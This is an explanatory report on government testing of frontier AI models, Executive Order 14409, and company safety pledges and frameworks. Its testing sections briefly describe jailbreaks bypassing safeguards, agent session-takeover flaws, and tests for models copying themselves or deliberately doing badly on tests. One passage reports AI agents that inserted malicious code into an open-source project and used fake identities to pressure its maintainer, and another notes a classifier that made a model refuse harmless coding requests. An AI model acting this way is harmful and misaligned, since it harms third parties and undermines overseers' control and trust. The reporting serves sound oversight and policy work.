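Institutes don't need a developer's permission to test a model that anyone can download. The American institute tested models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek this way in September 2025. When testers used a common trick for getting past safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models tested. DeepSeek had already released the model, so the test could not affect the decision to release it.

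### How a pre-deployment test works

Pre-deployment testing, in which an outside body tests a model before its release, starts with an agreement between that body and the developer. In August 2024 the US institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for access to their major new models before and after release. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), these agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests, and they left out some frontier developers. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in May 2026, as Axios reported in *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). By then the US body had completed more than 40 evaluations, according to the Miami Herald.

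Next, the developer gives the testers access. Testers who can use only the finished product see what it does for ordinary users, which may be much less than it could do without its safeguards. For cyber tests, UK AISI therefore disables some safety filters and lets the model use the open internet, according to its *Incident Report* (2026).

This way of testing has its own dangers. On 28 July 2026 the institute's security team noticed unusual data transfers out of its systems. AI agents running on Anthropic and OpenAI models had tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and had created fake online identities to pressure its maintainer, as Dunton reported in *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* (2026). The institute disclosed the incident within ten days.

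Testers often have little time. UK AISI and its American counterpart published a joint pre-deployment test of OpenAI's o1 model in December 2024 and warned that their time and resources had been limited. Testers may also see an unfinished version. In November 2025 UK AISI published results for a "pre-release snapshot" of Claude Opus 4.5, and a developer can keep changing a model after such a snapshot is taken.

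Testers look for dangerous skills, such as hacking or helping someone make a chemical or biological weapon, and try to break the safeguards that block users' access to those skills. The British institute also tests for abilities a model would need to evade human control, such as copying itself or deliberately doing badly in a test. The institutes usually report results as comparisons. In the o1 test, the American institute set the model 40 public hacking challenges. It solved 45 per cent, while the best of the other models tested solved 35 per cent.

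The developer sees the institute's findings and decides how to respond. The public learns of them mainly from the system card, a document the developer publishes with a new model, or from what the institute releases later. Rivals generally see no more than the public does.

No action is required after a bad test result, so the developer can fix the problem, postpone the release or go ahead with it anyway. When the US government announced its new agreements in May 2026, it did not disclose the terms or any controls that might follow from a test, according to *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models*.

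### What developers have changed

Developers have often chosen to fix the problems the institutes found. In 2025 the US body discovered two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. An attacker who exploited them could take over the agent's session about half the time. OpenAI says it fixed the flaws within one business day of hearing about them.

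British and American testers also found a jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards) that encoded harmful requests so that Anthropic's filters missed them. Anthropic says it restructured its safeguards to address the whole class of attack. UK AISI reports that its tests of biological safeguards with the two companies exposed dozens of vulnerabilities in total.

Safeguards have become harder to break over the same period. UK AISI compared two models released six months apart and found that, for some kinds of malicious request, the newer one took 40 times as much expert effort to jailbreak. Computer Weekly reported that the institute's experts once needed only minutes to find a jailbreak that worked on almost any request, but needed several hours after several generations of models.

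It is hard to tell how much of this the institutes caused, because Anthropic and OpenAI had their own reasons to improve and employed their own testers. The 40-fold figure also describes the best-protected models, and the British institute has found vulnerabilities in every system it has tested. But the companies fixed specific flaws that government testers reported, so the institutes have improved safety practice at least somewhat.

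Each of these cases ended in a repair, and the two institutes haven't slowed any developer down. A repair that takes a day barely affects a developer's position in the race, which may be why developers are so willing to make one. Neither institute has published a finding that would take six months to fix, which would be a much better test of the arrangement.

### From safety to security

In February 2025, three days after Britain refused to sign the Paris declaration, its technology secretary renamed the institute the AI Security Institute (AISI). He said it would focus on threats such as cyberattacks, crime, and chemical and biological weapons, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. This was a smaller change than it sounded, because bias had never been central to the institute's work and it continued to test whether models could evade human control.

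The American change went further. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, re-established the US institute as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* confirms the date. Lutnick complained that people had used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security". CAISI kept the agreements with developers and the tests for dangerous capabilities, but it also became responsible for assessing foreign AI systems and protecting American companies from burdensome rules abroad.

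A body with those tasks is partly an instrument of national competition. Republican Senator Ted Budd praised CAISI in a letter for publicising how Chinese models compare with American ones and for helping businesses "avoid unsafe Chinese platforms" (Senator Budd's office, 2026). The DeepSeek findings may well be correct, but Chinese developers have little reason to treat CAISI as neutral.

AISI is also much larger than CAISI. CAISI had about $15 million for 2026, including part of a loan, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, while AISI had almost six times as much money and more than three times the staff. The system cards for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models each list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none that CAISI found.

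### Executive Order 14409

President Trump gave the main role in testing models' hacking abilities to other agencies on 2 June 2026, when he signed Executive Order 14409. Its text, in the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, sets out this procedure:

1. Officials develop a classified test of AI models' cyber capabilities and a threshold on it. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which does electronic spying and defends government networks, decides which models reach the threshold and are therefore "covered frontier models".
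2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building is covered.
3. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that they can use the model to strengthen their defences before it spreads further.

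Developers can refuse at every stage. The order also rules out using this part to require a licence or approval for new models.

The order covers only hacking. A model that could help design a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not reach the threshold, though CAISI could still test it under its own agreements.

The length of the review was negotiated. A rejected draft from May would have given the government up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Even a full 30-day review need not delay a release, because the developer can finish its own tests and prepare the launch in that time. The Congressional Research Service warned that a review might be too short to find the risks, and that the scheme would have gaps if major developers declined to take part.

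Critics also questioned the test's staffing and rules. The Brennan Center, a legal research institute, pointed out that one of the three agencies setting it up, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, had lost a third of its staff under Trump. The Federation of American Scientists objects in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch a mistake. The order also contains no criteria for choosing trusted partners. The Federation proposes that federally funded research centres check the assessments and that NIST publish criteria for partners.

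By 3 August the Trump administration had finished its voluntary framework for testing AI models' hacking abilities, and it invited companies to the White House the next day to discuss it, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026). Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, describes the tests as a way to gauge these abilities before models' wider release. The announcement came days after Anthropic and OpenAI had disclosed that their AI tools had broken into other companies' systems. Officials didn't immediately explain what they would measure or how they would report the results, according to Rozen's *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (2026).

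The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). That month the government reached an agreement with the Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit that had sued for the documents under freedom-of-information law. The government later declined to produce key documents despite the agreement, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

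It makes sense to keep the test questions secret, because attackers could learn from them and developers could train their models to do well on them. Those reasons don't apply to a list of participating companies or to the rules for reporting a result. Without that information, a developer that gives the government its model for 30 days can't check for itself that its rivals do the same.

### What happened to CAISI

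A week after Trump signed the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its reviews of AI models while agencies put the order into effect. The story, summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, relied on unnamed sources and named Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, as one of the officials. A White House spokeswoman replied only that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda.

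Other evidence supports the report. Budd wrote to Cairncross on 26 June asking him to let CAISI publish where possible. Transformer, which spoke to two people familiar with CAISI's role, reported that CAISI was still testing models but that the administration had stopped its public assessments. In November an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), confirmed that the centre had stopped publishing its research. The halt is therefore well established, although the instruction is known only through unnamed sources.

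CAISI has also had trouble keeping a director. In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since. By October the centre had been renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and the administration was planning to move three of its senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026).

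Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's officials to report to it informally. Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute findings to suit the AI industry. Others think that closeness to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. There is no public evidence so far that anyone has changed a finding, but changes would be hard to detect while the centre publishes nothing.

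### The government blocks a model without its institute

The US government stopped a frontier model in June 2026, with little help from CAISI. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, along with Claude Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for a small group of cybersecurity partners. Amazon researchers then bypassed Fable's safeguards and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them.

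On 12 June Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreigner could use either model, including the company's own foreign employees. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls this use of export controls unprecedented. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

The company trained a new classifier, a small AI system that screens requests, and says it blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. The change also made Fable refuse more harmless coding requests. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong", according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The government lifted the controls on Fable on 30 June, and users regained access the next day.

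Unlike the earlier findings, this one kept a model off the market for nearly three weeks. But CAISI was only peripherally involved in the decision, which Transformer attributes to a struggle for influence among presidential advisers and business leaders. A Commerce Department official told Congress that other agencies had not formally reviewed the controls and were not required to (S&P Global, 2026).

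As a penalty, the suspension was poorly targeted. Anthropic had broken no agreement, and it said several weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. Those models stayed on sale. Other developers might conclude that they should test their safeguards more thoroughly, or that they should stay on good terms with the White House.

The suspension also made voluntary testing look less voluntary. Afterwards Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, along with staff and computing power for the tests. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, notes that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public, and that the risk of another shutdown could threaten those plans. Ropes & Gray (2026), in *Trump's AI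 Cybersecurity Order*, expects that companies could come to feel obliged to take part in the order's voluntary reviews. If the law firm is right, the tests may gain real consequences without any new law, although companies would have to guess when those consequences applied.

### The international network

In November 2024 ten governments formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. China is not a member, so the network includes only one of the two countries that matter most in the AI race.

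The network's members try to make their tests of AI models comparable, but the network doesn't approve models or set limits on them. A model can score quite differently depending on how testers phrase the questions, how many attempts they allow and which tools they provide. A result from one country is of little use to another if small differences like these could explain it.

Members have run joint tests to find where such differences arise. One exercise used ten languages, from English and Mandarin to Telugu and Kiswahili. Safeguards held up better in some languages than in others, and AI systems that graded the answers did not always agree with human graders. A later exercise, which UK AISI announced in July 2025, tested AI agents for fraud, cyberattacks and leaks of sensitive information. The researchers were mainly studying how to test agents, so they did not try to rank the models or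 say which were safe enough to release.

In December 2025 the members renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's announcement, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, says the name reflects the network's "evolving priorities" and helps it keep up with the technology. It also stresses that public trust is vital to AI adoption, much as the New Delhi declaration did two months later. Politics probably played a part too, though no member has given that as a reason. Britain and the United States had already dropped "safety" from the names of their own institutes, and the Trump administration could accept "measurement" more easily.

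The new name describes the work. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists what the members agree on. For example, testers should state a test's purpose in advance, describe their methods well enough for others to repeat them, and report how uncertain the results are. The members had not settled how much information testers should share, because a detailed account of a dangerous ability can help someone reproduce it.

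The network's members had finished their first guidance for outside evaluators by the time they met in Seoul in 2026, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The Canadian institute argued for as much openness as possible, except about details that could help attackers. The French institute advised testers with limited resources to begin by asking what decision a test will inform and which results would change it. Those questions would be hard to answer for most pre-deployment tests, because no one has said publicly which result would stop a release.

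### Can rivals rely on what the institutes find?

People who want rival developers to cooperate often see the institutes as a source of shared facts. Two companies or countries can't agree to hold back at a dangerous level of capability unless they can agree on when a model has reached it. Jake Taylor, who says he established CAISI, takes roughly this view in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (2026). He warns that AI's capabilities are growing faster than anyone's ability to check them, and calls for standard tests with public results.

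The opposing view is that an institute can't be independent of developers that decide whether it can test their models. A company embarrassed by an institute's findings may deny it access to the next model. According to Transformer, nobody at the frontier developers or in the US government has a legal duty to listen to CAISI.

There is little sign so far that developers have pressured the institutes, though the worry that they might is reasonable. AISI still reports that it can break every system it tests, and Anthropic and OpenAI still give it access. OpenAI even asked the US government to strengthen CAISI. The pressure in the United States came from the White House, which removed a director and stopped the reports. A legal right of access would help institutes deal with reluctant developers, but it wouldn't protect them from their own governments.

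In summer 2026 a US House committee considered a bill that would write CAISI's role into law and authorise $20 million for the centre, according to Transformer. The bill would make it harder for an administration to abolish CAISI, but developers could still refuse to submit their models.

The institutes also miss some of developers' progress because their tests are tied to releases. A developer that keeps its strongest model in-house and uses it to build the next one may have nothing to submit for months. This kind of delay can undermine restraint in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Daily access to models in training would shorten the delay, but developers would have to trust the testers with their most valuable secrets.

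Publishing more would not necessarily help either, because the institutes tend to publish findings about how capable models are, but a developer needs to know whether its rivals are keeping to the same precautions. The comparison for o1 and CAISI's reports on DeepSeek are examples of such findings. An institute could instead publish which developers submitted a model before release, how long the testers had it, and whether the developer fixed the serious problems they found, all without releasing any scores.

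## Pledges that companies made to governments

Leading AI companies made eight commitments to the White House in 2023, and many of the same companies made another set at the Seoul summit in 2024. Governments haven't published a list of which developers keep their promises, though rivals might find one more useful than more test scores. Outside researchers have compiled similar lists for these two sets of pledges.

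The companies told the White House that they would test, protect and report on their models, but did not promise to withhold any. In Seoul they promised that, in extreme cases, they would not build or release a model.

### Eight promises to the White House

In July 2023 the Biden administration announced commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked what all 16 had done. They turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and gave a company a point for each question they could answer "yes" from its own published documents.

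| What the companies promised | Questions | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Test models for dangers, using insiders and outsiders | 3 | 35% |
| Share information about risks with governments and other companies | 4 | 53% |
| Protect unreleased models from theft | 3 | 17% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 2 | 34% |
| Label AI-made audio and images | 4 | 92% |
| Report publicly on models' abilities, limits and risks | 7 | 64% |
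| Do research on risks to society | 4 | 55% |
| Use AI to help with society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% |

The 16 companies averaged 53.3 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and Apple lowest, at 13 per cent. Apple had signed only five months before the researchers stopped collecting evidence.

Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies on 30 questions, using only what the companies had published about themselves by 31 December 2024, not leaks or press reports. Two of the four researchers separately assigned all 480 scores and agreed on 363, or about three-quarters. All four then settled the rest together. Wang and colleagues say much of the disagreement arose because the commitments were so vague. For example, companies committed "generally" to protecting children, without saying from what or how.

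The commitments were also narrow. The July 2023 promises about particular models covered only those more powerful than any then on the market, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies*. A company that stayed slightly behind the leaders had therefore committed to very little. The September version instead compared new models with each company's own best model.

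Neither version said what would happen to a company that broke a promise. Davis Wright Tremaine pointed out that the Federal Trade Commission, which protects American consumers, has sometimes treated a broken public promise as deception. Such a case would be hard to bring over a promise that nobody can define. President Trump later revoked Biden's executive order on AI but left the commitments in place. In September 2026, his administration collected a new set of voluntary pledges.

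### Protecting the weights

The companies did worst on protecting their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards, so a single theft could undo many other precautions.

The companies promised to invest in protecting their unreleased model weights. Wang and colleagues drew three questions from the wording of that promise: whether the company keeps its weights in "an appropriately secure environment", whether it has a programme for detecting insider threats, such as employees who might steal a model, and whether it lets only people whose jobs require it work with the weights.

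Only five companies earned any points for their own security measures. General good practice earned no points. Inflection said that it restricted access to its data and code, but it got no point because it didn't mention model weights. Meta said that it intended to set up insider threat detection, but it got no point because it gave no evidence that it had.

| | Secure environment | Insider threat programme | Restricted access to weights |
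|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | No | Yes |
| Microsoft | Yes | No | Yes |
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | No |
| Amazon | Yes | No | No |
| Google | No | No | Yes |

The researchers' headline figures are an average score of 17 per cent, with 11 companies at zero. One of the 11 is Palantir, which as far as they knew was not developing frontier models. Their detailed tables give Palantir full marks by default, which raises the average to 23 per cent and leaves 10 companies at zero.

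Some of the zero scores matter less than others. Meta lets anyone download the weights of its main Llama models, so it has much less to protect once a model is released. Scale AI mostly supplies data and testing to other developers. Wang and colleagues recommend tailoring future commitments to what each company does.

### What a zero means

A company that scored zero may still have protected its weights. Only one of the eight commitments, the one on public reporting, was a promise to publish anything. Companies may also have good reason to keep quiet about security, since details of their defences could help a thief.

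Wang and colleagues accept both points. They reply that at least one company gave a public answer to each of the three security questions, so the others could probably say more without putting their models at risk. That seems right, and it is a reason for companies to disclose more, but it doesn't show that the silent ones broke their pledges.

A low score is therefore weak evidence that a company broke its pledge, but good evidence that its rivals can't tell whether it did. That uncertainty may be as serious an obstacle to restraining competition as a broken pledge, because in an assurance game a developer gains no confidence from precautions that its rival takes in secret.

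Public reporting is a fairer test of whether companies keep their promises, because they had promised to publish this information. The average score was 64 per cent, and Wang and colleagues found that only Anthropic satisfied all seven questions. OpenAI missed two, on its model's limitations and appropriate uses.

All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which also helps advertise the models. Only five (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) reported safety tests for severe risks, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon. Microsoft and Nvidia published some safety results, but none about weapons.

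Even on this commitment, a missing point isn't always a breach. Companies had promised to publish tests for dangerous abilities only as far as they could do so responsibly, and each company decided how far that was. But the promise also covered reporting their models' effects on matters such as fairness and bias, and nine of the 16 companies got no point for that. Caution about weapons seems unlikely to explain those missing points.

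Other scores are generous. Eight of the 16 companies made no audio or image models, so they automatically got all four points for labelling AI-made content. Those four points add 13 percentage points to a company's score, as much as Apple's entire score. Every company also got a point for belonging to a safety consortium run by the US government, regardless of what it did there.

The researchers also gave companies credit for helpful steps even when their other actions worked against the same goal. Meta got its point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms makes it harder to detect child abuse. The average of 53.3 per cent could therefore be too high, because some points were given too easily, but it could also be too low, because companies do things that they don't publish.

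### Why early signatories scored higher

The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 per cent, compared with 45 per cent for the eight that signed in September. The gap was wider between members and non-members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023. Its six members averaged 74 per cent, and the other ten companies averaged 41 per cent.

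Signing early and joining the Forum are hard to separate as possible causes of better behaviour, because the July signatories were the Forum's six members plus Inflection. Inflection scored 37 per cent, below the September average, possibly because Microsoft had hired away most of its staff in March 2024. One company is weak evidence either way, but nothing in the scores suggests that signing early helped a company that stayed outside the Forum.

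The scores also don't show that signing changed anything. Nobody scored the companies before they signed, so those with high scores may have been doing most of these things already. Wang and colleagues suspect this, since even the September group had more than 15 months to publish evidence. The early signatories also include some of the largest companies in the world, which can afford big safety and policy teams to produce the kind of documents that earned points.

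Membership of the Forum also raised a company's score directly. Two of the 30 questions were about sharing information with other companies, and the researchers gave members both points for belonging. This accounts for about 5 points of the 34-percentage-point gap between members and non-members.

A better study would score the same companies before and after they signed and compare them with similar companies that never signed. Failing that, Wang and colleagues suggest that signatories publish a report six months after making a commitment, describing what they did about each point and what they would have done anyway. Anthropic already keeps a public page that matches each of its commitments to its actions, though readers have to trust its own account of what it would have done otherwise.

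### Seoul: a promise with a deadline

On 21 May 2024, 16 companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists them. Several had made no promises to the White House, including Elon Musk's xAI, the French developer Mistral and the Chinese developer Zhipu.

Each company promised to publish a safety framework, which is a policy on which model capabilities it treats as dangerous and what it will do about them. It had to do so by the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. The full text is in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an entry in a database of AI policy documents. Under it, a company should:

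1. set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable without adequate safeguards
2. check how close its models are to those thresholds, before release and, where appropriate, before and during training
3. explain how it will keep the risks below the thresholds
4. continue developing or releasing a model only if it judges that the remaining risks would stay below them.

The companies promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if safeguards can't keep the risks below the thresholds. Yoshua Bengio, who led the international scientific report on AI safety, welcomed this as a commitment to halt dangerous models until companies could make them safe.

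The promise contains no exception for a company whose rivals continue. A signatory that followed it literally might have to wait while others released their models, which is the worst outcome for that company in both the prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game.

In practice, each company decides where its thresholds lie, whether a model has reached them and whether its safeguards are good enough. Governments and others may give advice but have no veto. A company under pressure to ship could therefore judge any of these more leniently and still keep its promise.

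The signatories agreed that they could change their frameworks as long as they explained the changes in public. They can also withhold information if publishing it would increase risk, or would reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the benefit for society.

### Who met the deadline

It is much easier to check whether a company has published a framework than whether it would obey one. Four more companies joined after the summit: 01.AI, Magic, MiniMax and Nvidia. The evaluator METR keeps a list of what all 20 have published. In December 2025 METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* showed the following:

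| What they had published | Signatories |
|---|---|
| A safety framework (12) | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI |
| Something narrower (2) | IBM, Samsung |
| No framework (6) | 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu |

IBM had summarised its existing rules for managing AI but had not provided a framework for severe risks, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on its devices. Ten of the original 16 signatories had done what they promised.

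In March 2025, a month after the deadline, the same 12 companies had frameworks, though METR listed xAI's as a draft. The companies that had missed the deadline evidently felt little pressure to catch up. xAI finished its framework in August 2025, six months late.

By July 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published fuller versions of their frameworks, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, still thought the frameworks had "weak teeth". It also observed that the revisions came as legal deadlines approached in the United States and the EU, so they can't be credited to the Seoul promise alone.

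The evidence that the Seoul commitments changed behaviour is stronger than the evidence for the White House ones. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had frameworks before the Seoul summit, and Google DeepMind had published its own four days earlier. Nine more companies followed within ten months. Several of them, including Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, published in February 2025, shortly before the Paris summit or as it opened.

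Some of these companies might have written a framework anyway, because customers and investors were starting to ask for one. But so many probably would not have finished in the same month without a deadline. The companies had promised a specific document by a set date, and anyone could check whether it existed.

Not every published framework meets the Seoul terms. The December 2025 version of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) found capability thresholds in nine of the 12 frameworks, conditions for halting a release in nine, and conditions for halting development in eight. Only Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 had both kinds of halting condition. Fewer than a third of the 20 signatories had therefore published conditions for both parts of the promise not to "develop or deploy".

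### Chinese companies

Zhipu was the only Chinese company to sign in Seoul. MiniMax and 01.AI had signed by February 2025, when MLex (2025) reported a significant increase in Chinese signatories three days before the Paris summit. By December 2025, none of the three companies had published a framework, and neither DeepSeek nor Alibaba had signed.

Chinese companies have made similar pledges at home. In December 2024, 17 of them, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed AI Safety Commitments organised by the AI Industry Alliance of China, an industry body with close links to the government. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, found them strikingly similar to the Seoul commitments. In both, companies promise to test their models for severe threats, be open about what the models can and can't do, and organise themselves internally to keep the models secure.

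The think tank hoped the similarity would help companies from different countries agree on best practice at the Paris summit. But the Paris declaration set no thresholds, and the Chinese companies have been slow to publish their own. A comparison in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (November 2025) lists frameworks for five American developers but none for DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud or Z.ai (formerly Zhipu).

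Chinese law does require companies to assess and register a chatbot before they offer it to the public, although the rules focus on political and other forbidden content. Some companies may also test for severe risks and keep the results private. As with the White House scores, an American developer has little way of knowing whether they do, so the Chinese pledges give it little reason to slow down.

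### Accusations of breach

Critics have accused several American companies of breaking their promises, and many of these disputes are about what the company had promised.

A year after the first White House commitments, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* reported that Microsoft and Meta did not seem to test whether their models could copy themselves, a danger the companies had promised to give "significant attention". Meta replied that it tested whether its models could carry out cyberattacks on their own, which it thought could be an early sign that they could copy themselves. This test is reasonable, but Meta had promised a different one. Wang and colleagues later found that only OpenAI and Anthropic had documented tests for all the dangers listed in the commitments.

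The promise to reward outsiders for reporting flaws was vaguer, and assessors disagreed about whether OpenAI had kept it. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher, told Transformer that OpenAI's reward scheme left out flaws in the models themselves, though he conceded that the promise was worded so loosely that even a scheme with large gaps arguably complied. Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI full marks on the commitment because the company had extended its scheme to cover flaws in the models.

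The accusation most relevant to competition concerns GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had rushed the model's safety tests into one week and had planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe. One insider told the newspaper, "We basically failed at the process." OpenAI denied cutting corners but admitted that the launch had been stressful for its staff.

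If the report is accurate, OpenAI limited its testing to fit the launch date, when it should have chosen the date based on the results. Even so, it may not have broken its promise, because the companies had agreed to test their models before release, but not to test for any minimum time or to delay a release if the results were worrying.

Google faced a similar dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model. It made the model available to the public on 25 March 2025 but published no safety report until 16 April, 22 days later. That report was six pages long, and a fuller one followed at the end of the month. Google had promised under the White House commitments to report on all "new significant model releases", and in Seoul to be open about how it was carrying out its safety commitments.

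At first, Google said the release was experimental and that it would publish a report when the model became generally available. Neither set of commitments specifies whether an experimental release counts or how soon a report must follow. OpenAI made a similar distinction that April, when it released GPT-4.1 without a safety report and told TechCrunch that the model didn't need one because it wasn't a frontier model.

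In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. PauseAI, which campaigns to halt development of the most powerful AI, organised the letter. Google replied that it was keeping its public commitments, including those from Seoul, and that Gemini 2.5 had gone through rigorous safety checks, some by Britain's AI Security Institute.

The parliamentarians had the stronger argument about the promise's purpose, since people were already using the model before the report was available. Google had a fair defence because the promise's wording set no deadline. The companies and governments in Seoul had not appointed anyone to settle such disagreements, so Google faced criticism but no formal penalty.

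For those 22 days, Google's rivals could try the new model and see how good it was, but they couldn't read what Google had done to make it safe. A late report doesn't mean the testing was late, and Google may have taken every precaution it should have.

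## Company safety frameworks and the promise to pause

Frontier developers use the safety frameworks they promised in Seoul to set out when they would hold a model back. A framework can therefore include a promise to slow down, unlike the White House pledges. Anthropic's framework is the best test of whether a company will keep such a promise under competition. Anthropic wrote the first framework, promised in it to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models, and withdrew the promise in February 2026 because its rivals might not pause too.

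### From a threshold to a decision

A company that follows a safety framework sets a capability threshold, tests whether a model has reached it, adds the safeguards required at that level, and then decides whether to continue training the model or release it.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets one threshold at models that can significantly help someone with basic technical training, such as a science degree, make and use chemical or biological weapons. The safeguards for these models include classifiers that block dangerous requests, rewards for outsiders who find jailbreaks, and protection against theft of the model's weights.

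Testing is the hardest step, because it is easier to show that a model has a skill than that it lacks one. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the company's threshold for automating AI research. Its own employees made that decision, and the company wanted to sell the model. Anthropic admitted that ruling out that a model had reached the threshold was becoming "increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgement than it would like.

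METR compared 12 frameworks and found that only eight include conditions for halting development. The frameworks are otherwise similar. Most set thresholds for biological weapons and cyberattacks, and several also cover AI that speeds up AI research. They usually describe how the company protects its model weights, how often it tests its models, who is responsible for decisions and how the policy can change.

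In December 2025 researchers at SaferAI, an independent French non-profit, scored the same 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ran from 8 to 35 per cent. A company that copied every good practice from the other frameworks would still have scored only 52 per cent. Almost none had set a numerical limit on the risk they would accept, or a clear level of capability at which they would pause development.

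Those criteria are demanding for a young industry. An aircraft maker can put a number on acceptable risk because it has decades of accident records, but AI developers have no similar records of catastrophes. Naming a capability level that triggers a pause would be much easier, so that omission is harder to excuse.

The Future of Life Institute grades companies on their safety work as a whole. Its highest mark in December 2025 was a C+, for Anthropic and OpenAI.

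The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, helps its members write and apply their frameworks. It publishes guidance on setting thresholds and running tests, and it has raised money for outside safety research. In March 2025 its members agreed to share information about threats, vulnerabilities and worrying new capabilities.

That agreement could give rivals some of the assurance they need, since a member might warn the others that its model had reached a dangerous level. But the Forum doesn't approve its members' frameworks or penalise companies that ignore their own. xAI and the Chinese developers were also not members when Wang and colleagues did their scoring.

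### The first promise and its escape clause

The first version of Anthropic's policy, from September 2023, defined levels of capability and the safeguards each required. Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI.

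The promise allowed Anthropic to loosen its rules in an extreme emergency, after consulting governments. The company's example was a rogue state scaling up AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent.

Version 2 of Anthropic's policy, from October 2024, kept the promise to pause but broadened the escape clause to cover ordinary competitors, so the promise was weakest when a careless rival was close. Anthropic could lower its own requirements if another developer had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, and so put the world at serious risk. The rationale was that Anthropic's model would then add little to the danger. Anthropic would also have to acknowledge the overall risk publicly and press the US government to regulate.

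Anthropic also loosened some smaller requirements. After the first year, it reported a few lapses, including a round of tests that it finished three days late. It then extended the interval between tests from three months to six because, it said, rushing makes the tests worse.

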